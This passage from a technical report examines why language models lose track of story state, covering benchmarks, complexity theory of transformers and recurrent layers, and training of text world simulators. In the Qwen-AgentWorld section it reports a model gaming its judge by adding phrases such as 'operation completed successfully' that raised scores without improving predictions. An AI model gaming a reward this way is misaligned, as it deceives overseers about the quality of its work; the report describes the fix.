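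These findings suggest using a record when the full history is too long or too expensive to include, and keeping the original text available for checking. When the whole story fits in the input, a check that can reject a bad scene seems more promising than a record that repeats the facts, though WSE-bench didn't test such a check.

### Why GPT-5.6-sol scored 99.0

Across all 12 designs, GPT-5.6-sol averaged a consistency score of 99.0 on WSE-bench and produced 97.6 percent of the planned steps. On NCP-Bench, only 42 percent of the best model's stories lasted 20 turns. These measures differ slightly because the 99.0 is an average over all 20 steps. If the risk of a contradiction were the same at every step, about 98 percent of the WSE-bench stories would reach step 20 without one. The chance of failure would then be about 0.1 percent per step, compared with 4.2 percent per turn on NCP-Bench.

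WSE-bench and NCP-Bench differ most obviously in their players. WSE-bench's player chooses at random among three options that the tested system wrote, so the options usually fit the story. NCP-Bench's player can type anything and tries to expose an inconsistency. A player who picks "look for Tom" from a menu tests the story's consistency less than one who insists on unlocking the cabinet.

The models differ too. The best model on NCP-Bench was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and GPT-5.6-sol is newer. Neither study tested both models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from progress between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-sol.

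NCP-Bench also has a broader criterion than WSE-bench. It ends a run when the narrator contradicts a fact, breaks a rule of the plot or ignores the player, while WSE-bench's consistency score counts only contradictions. Contradicted facts made up 40 of the 95 conflicts recorded for GPT-5.2. If they made up the same share of conflicts in the first 20 turns and nothing else had ended a run, about 70 percent of its stories would have lasted that long (0.42^(40/95) ≈ 0.69). The narrower criterion could therefore account for about half of the gap in survival at step 20, and the player, the model and differences between the judges could account for the rest.

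GPT-5.6-sol had a high consistency score on WSE-bench, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was less consistent, had the highest average richness, 68.0. Grok-4.3 produced almost as many of the planned steps as GPT-5.6-sol but scored only 40.8 for richness. Among the five Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were much better at continuing a story to the end, but consistency and richness didn't rise reliably with size.

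## Can state tracking be built or trained into the model itself?

An external record doesn't help if the narrator ignores it. A network that tracked the story in its own activations wouldn't need one, and researchers have tried to get closer to this with new network designs and training methods. Mathematics partly answers whether this is possible by showing which kinds of tracking an ordinary transformer probably can't do for inputs of every length.

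### Five cups and a key

If a key is under the first of five cups, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 3, and then those in positions 3 and 5, moves the key to position 5. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 3. To find the key, you need to know every swap and the order they came in. A sentence such as "The key is now in the drawer" is much easier to follow, because a reader can forget everywhere the key was before.

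One person following n swaps needs n steps, but a team can be faster. With eight swaps, four people each combine two neighboring swaps into one rearrangement, two people combine those four results into two, and one person combines the last two. That takes three rounds, and sixteen swaps take four. In general, the team needs about log₂ n rounds. As far as anyone knows, no team of reasonable size can finish in a fixed number of rounds however large n gets.

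A transformer layer is like one of these rounds, since it processes all the words at once, and the number of layers is fixed. The computer scientist William Merrill and several colleagues have worked out what follows from this. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, compare two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains those that circuits with a constant number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. NC¹ also allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the length. Transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, while following five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹. (With four cups or fewer, the problem is in TC⁰.)

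So if the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through sequences of every length. Most specialists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still had to assume it.

State-space models, a family that includes S4 and Mamba, seemed to offer a way around the limit. They keep a memory h of fixed size and update it with each new word x:

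hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ.

In S4, the table of numbers A is the same for every word. In Mamba it varies, but every number off its diagonal is zero, so entries in the memory can grow or shrink but can't swap places. Merrill and colleagues proved that both designs, like transformers, can solve only problems in TC⁰. An older kind of recurrent network, which passes its memory through a nonlinear function at every word, can follow the cups with a single layer.

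Their experiments agreed with the theory. One-layer recurrent networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew. They also needed more layers for an easier problem in TC⁰, so a network can fail to learn a method that the theory doesn't rule out.

### Writing down the steps

With a chain of thought, a model can write the key's position after each swap ("3", then "5"), so it only has to combine the last number with the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number grows only logarithmically, the model gains little. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified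 network. If the chain can be any length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

Adding layers also helps, and not many are needed. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) estimates in its introduction that, in theory, a 32-layer transformer can follow about 107 updates and an 80-layer one about 440,000. A formula later in the paper gives about half as many updates.

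Training might still not find such a solution. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on sequences of rearrangements and examined them with probes and interventions. If a network followed the rearrangements one at a time, each layer would take it one step further along the sequence. The team found no sign of this. The networks learned one of two shortcuts instead:

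- The first works like the team with the cups. After layer l, the activations at each word combine the last 2ˡ rearrangements, so the stretch they cover doubles with every layer.
- The second starts by working out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which takes only a fixed number of layers and rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. It then combines neighboring rearrangements to choose among the rest.

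The second shortcut was harder for networks to learn reliably, which sometimes made them less accurate on long sequences. Networks learned one shortcut or the other largely by chance, although an extra stage of training could steer them. In both shortcuts, the middle layers represent the combined effect of a stretch of swaps, and the actual order of the objects appears only once that stretch reaches back to the start of the sequence.

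### Do stories need this kind of tracking?

The 2024 paper lists tracking characters and objects in a long narrative among the problems that transformers can't solve in general. But the difficulty depends on how the story describes each change. Merrill and colleagues point out that Kim and Schuster's boxes task isn't one of these hard problems, but following a story in which people trade coins is.

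StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, divides changes into four kinds of increasing difficulty. This report adds story examples to the paper's programming ones.

| Kind of change | In a program | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | Anna has green eyes |
| Replace it with a stated value | x = 4 | Tom puts the key in the drawer |
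| Change it relative to its old value | x = x + 5 | Anna flips the light switch again |
| Copy or swap values | x = y | Anna and Tom trade coats |

Stories mostly use the first two kinds, where a reader needs only the latest statement about each thing. The cabinet story is harder because the key moves with the coat, but finding the key still takes only a few steps. If a necklace changed hands twenty times in a novel, the team with the cups could work out who had it in five rounds. A real model also needs its layers to process everything else in the text, but these limits can hardly explain why a model with dozens of layers writes that Anna uses a key that Tom has.

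Models can lose track of state in long lists of changes. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on StateBench's two easier kinds of change. On the two harder kinds, they did no better than guessing once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. StateBench's texts consist almost entirely of updates, so a story of 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) would contain far fewer such changes.

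### Recurrent layers in a language model

Newer recurrent designs can swap entries in their memory and are still fast to train. One of them, Gated DeltaNet, multiplies the memory by a table that depends on the current word. Leaving out some scaling factors, the original version uses I − kkᵀ and an extended version uses I − 2kkᵀ, where I leaves the memory unchanged and k is a list of numbers computed from the word. For k = (1, −1)/√2, they turn a memory of two numbers (u, v) into

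((u + v)/2, (u + v)/2)  and  (v, u).

Suppose the memory is (1, 0), meaning that Anna has the key and Tom doesn't. After Anna gives Tom the key, the memory in the original version becomes (½, ½), which no longer shows who has it. In the extended version it becomes (0, 1), which is correct.

One drawback of a recurrent layer is its fixed-size memory. In *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recurrent Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte, while a full attention layer stores 512 megabytes for a text of 32,000 tokens. The attention layer can therefore look up an exact phrase from chapter one that the recurrent layer had no room to keep. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes the two as complementary, with recurrence suited to ordered updates and attention to recall.

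A hybrid model with both attention and recurrent layers can solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Suppose there are five letters in five envelopes, and someone keeps swapping letters between envelopes. To report the text of the letter now in the first envelope, a model has to follow the swaps and then recall what that letter says. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve a problem of this form at any length, while a purely recurrent model can't, and neither can a transformer if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Small models they trained on the task behaved as predicted.

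They then trained Olmo Hybrid, a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, to compare with Olmo 3, a transformer of about the same size. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49 percent less training text. On RULER, a standard test of long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. More than half of that gain came from a different way of handling word positions. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. At 4,000 tokens, it did slightly worse than the transformer.

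StateBench shows how much state tracking depends on training. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks directly on texts with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Networks with Gated DeltaNet layers stayed accurate on the first three kinds of change. Transformers became unreliable on texts longer than those they had trained on, and never fully learned the hardest kind. But Olmo Hybrid, which was trained on ordinary text, did no better than guessing on the hardest kind at any length, and neither did Olmo 3. Olmo Hybrid's design allows it to follow swaps, but it apparently didn't learn to do so from ordinary text.

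Several larger hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without the extension. *M²RNN* (2026) goes further than the extension and proposes bringing back nonlinear recurrent networks for large language models, partly because tracking chess moves and running programs can be as hard as following the five cups.

### Training a model to predict what happens next

If ordinary text doesn't teach a model to track state, more specific training might. The simulators in *From Word to World* learned through ordinary next-token prediction to produce each recorded response from what came before it. This training treats every recorded word alike, so writing "a coat" instead of "the coat" counts as a mistake, just as putting the key in the wrong pocket does.

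Reinforcement learning scores the whole prediction. The model writes several predictions for the same action, a program compares each with what really happened, and training makes the better ones more likely. If prediction i gets reward Rᵢ, its advantage over the rest of the group is

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose Tom puts on the coat, and the model correctly predicts that he now has the key in only one of four attempts. If a correct prediction earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the correct prediction has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the example. A model therefore has to be right sometimes before this training can help.

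In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this on ByteSized32-State-Prediction, the dataset of small text games previously used to test GPT-4 as a simulator. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never predicted a change correctly, so they first trained it on answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then compared two rewards for reinforcement learning, one based only on whether the prediction was right or wrong and one tailored to the task. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

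| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.0 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| Plus right-or-wrong reward | 73.6 | 33.1 | 57.0 |
| Plus tailored reward | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

The small model almost matches GPT-4 overall, but mainly because it is better at recognizing when nothing changes. Judging from the percentages, about 59 percent of the test cases involved no change, so a program that always repeated the previous state would score about 59 percent overall. Recognizing that a fact still holds is part of tracking a story, since most things stay the same from one sentence to the next, but the small model got two thirds of the changes wrong.

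*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes much larger models that simulate seven kinds of software environment, including command-line terminals, web pages and Android apps. The models first trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions by next-token prediction. They then trained on about 7,000 examples that contain reasoning about the next state followed by a prediction of it, and finally with reinforcement learning.

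Exact matching would be too strict for these environments, since no model can predict a random process number. Nine tenths of the reward therefore comes from a model judge, which compares the prediction with the real response and scores its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The other tenth comes from programs that check specific facts. During training, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without improving its predictions. The team countered this with the factual checks and stricter instructions for the judge. A narrator trained with a judge could learn to add similar phrases, such as that everything was exactly where Anna had left it.

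On the team's own benchmark, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for its base model and 58.3 for GPT-5.4. The smaller model improved from 47.7 to 56.4. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone improved predictions by 5 to 12 points in three other environments. The team concludes that models learn general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. That is plausible, but the benchmark uses the same five criteria as the reward, so some of the improvement may come from learning what judges prefer.

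The benchmark also gives the model the true history before every prediction, so it doesn't measure how errors build up over a rollout. None of the seven environments involves storytelling, although the team had the model simulate invented worlds in which other models practiced searching for information. Search agents trained in controlled simulations scored 50.3 percent on real search tasks, while agents trained with a live search engine scored 45.6 percent. The simulations were useful for practice, but this doesn't show that they were consistent, because an agent can learn to search well in a world that sometimes contradicts itself.

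This kind of training is hard to apply directly to fiction because a new story has no true next event to compare a prediction with. A team could instead train a model on text games, where a program determines what happens next, and then test whether the model's stories become more consistent.

### A summary that the model has to use

Because Qwen-AgentWorld predicts from the full history, a correct prediction doesn't show that it had a record of the current state. It could have looked up the relevant line when it needed it, as CodeLlama-13B did with the boxes. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, rule this out by making the model predict from a written summary. If h is the history, ŝ the summary, a the action and ô the predicted response, their model works in three stages:

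ŝₜ ~ p(· | hₜ),

ŝₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | ŝₜ, aₜ),

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | ŝₜ₊₁, aₜ).

Only the first stage has access to the history. After scene 2 of the cabinet story, it might write "coat in hall, key in coat". When Tom puts on the coat, the second stage changes this to "coat with Tom, key in coat", and the third can describe Tom finding a key in the pocket. If the first summary leaves out the key, the later stages can't recover that information.

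This lets us judge the summary by the predictions. If they are as good as possible, the summary must contain everything in the history that matters for the next response. Gao and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold for a "leaky" model, which receives the history as well as the summary. Such a model could write the same meaningless summary every time and still predict perfectly. The narrators in WSE-bench were leaky because they received the complete story along with their memory record, so their consistency scores don't show whether the record was any good.

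To train the model, the team generates several summaries of the same history, several updates of each summary, and several responses from each update. A program scores each response by how many facts it gets right, and each summary gets the average score of the responses that came from it. Smaller, additional rewards encourage summaries that are compact, free of repetition and consistent with the predicted response.

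In TextWorld's more complex situations, the strict version of Qwen3-32B predicted responses about as well as the leaky version, with F1 scores of 0.706 and 0.693, but its summaries were more accurate, at 0.531 compared with 0.425. The relative difference grew when the models had to build each state on the previous one. After nine steps, the strict version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.210 for its summaries, compared with 0.106 for the leaky version. Gao and colleagues highlight this 98 percent improvement, but most of the relevant facts were still missing or wrong.

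A model that can't reread the history also can't recover from a bad summary. This matters more in fiction than in a game about cooking, since a reader can't tell which detail will become important. While Anna talks about the garden, a model can predict the next sentence well from a summary that leaves out the key. In the rollout experiments, the summaries did retain some facts for later use, but over only nine steps, a much shorter span than several chapters of a story. The tests also covered only two artificial game worlds, and the summaries used the games' own list of possible facts. A narrator working only from such a list would also lose the tone and wording of the earlier scenes.

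### Predicting representations instead of words

LeCun's proposal moves the prediction out of language altogether. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder turns the present situation x and a later situation y into lists of numbers. A predictor then tries to get from the first list to the second, given the action a. Training reduces the distance

D(Pred(Enc(x), a), Enc(y)).

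Because the system compares representations, it can ignore unpredictable details. From a video of Anna turning the key, it could predict an open cabinet without predicting every reflection on the glass. Training also has to stop the encoder from giving every situation the same representation, which would make prediction easy but useless.

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *World Models* that language models generally lack a persistent representation of the world's state and struggle with long-term planning. They present JEPA as an alternative with a theoretical basis. The main result they cite for it in their introduction is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which can support robot planning. That is evidence about physical scenes, and it doesn't show that a model can keep track of facts in a story, such as who knows a secret.

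A comparison by Gao and colleagues is closer to stories. They built a version of their strict model that stores the state as a fixed number of learned vectors instead of text. With Qwen3-32B, the vector version scored 0.547 on TextWorld's more complex situations, while the version with written summaries scored 0.706. The vector version isn't a JEPA, because it was still trained to reproduce the next response in words. But the result suggests that a fixed-size store is poorly suited to a growing list of facts.

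Ignoring detail is also riskier in a story than in a video. The reflections on the cabinet will never matter, but the author may have mentioned the coat pocket because it will matter later. A JEPA trained to predict only the next few sentences could drop the pocket as noise, so it would have to learn from events much later in the story.

### Can written reasoning and tools do the same job?

Zhu suggests that language models may already learn much of what a separate world model would provide. Text is full of actions and their consequences, and the same training objective can teach a model about both. A model has to predict the result of an action to continue "Tom put on Anna's coat, reached into the pocket and found", and it has to choose an action to continue "Anna needed the key, so she". Zhu adds that training through interaction can strengthen these abilities, as it did to some extent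 in RLVR-World and Qwen-AgentWorld.

Written reasoning could then supply the missing sequential steps, and tools could provide lasting memory. StateBench's tasks are essentially short programs, so a model that can run code could solve even the longest ones by running them. With a story, the model would first have to turn the prose into code, which would introduce the same translation errors that affect external records.

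The theory supports this reply only if the model writes down enough steps, and the right ones. The commercial models that failed on StateBench's longest inputs are reasoning models, so being able to reason in writing didn't ensure that they kept track. In the cabinet story, two steps would be enough: the key is in the coat, and Tom has the coat. But something has to prompt the model to write them before it writes that Anna unlocks the cabinet. A recurrent layer updates its memory at every word, whether or not anything prompts a check, and this is the best reason to think a new architecture could help with fiction.

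Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be good models for testing whether recurrence helps, since they differ in little besides the recurrent layers. Both could continue the story from the end of scene 4, with and without written reasoning, in the version where Tom takes the coat and the one where he takes an umbrella. If recurrence helps, Anna should open the cabinet less often in Olmo Hybrid's continuations than in Olmo 3's when Tom has the coat, even without written reasoning.
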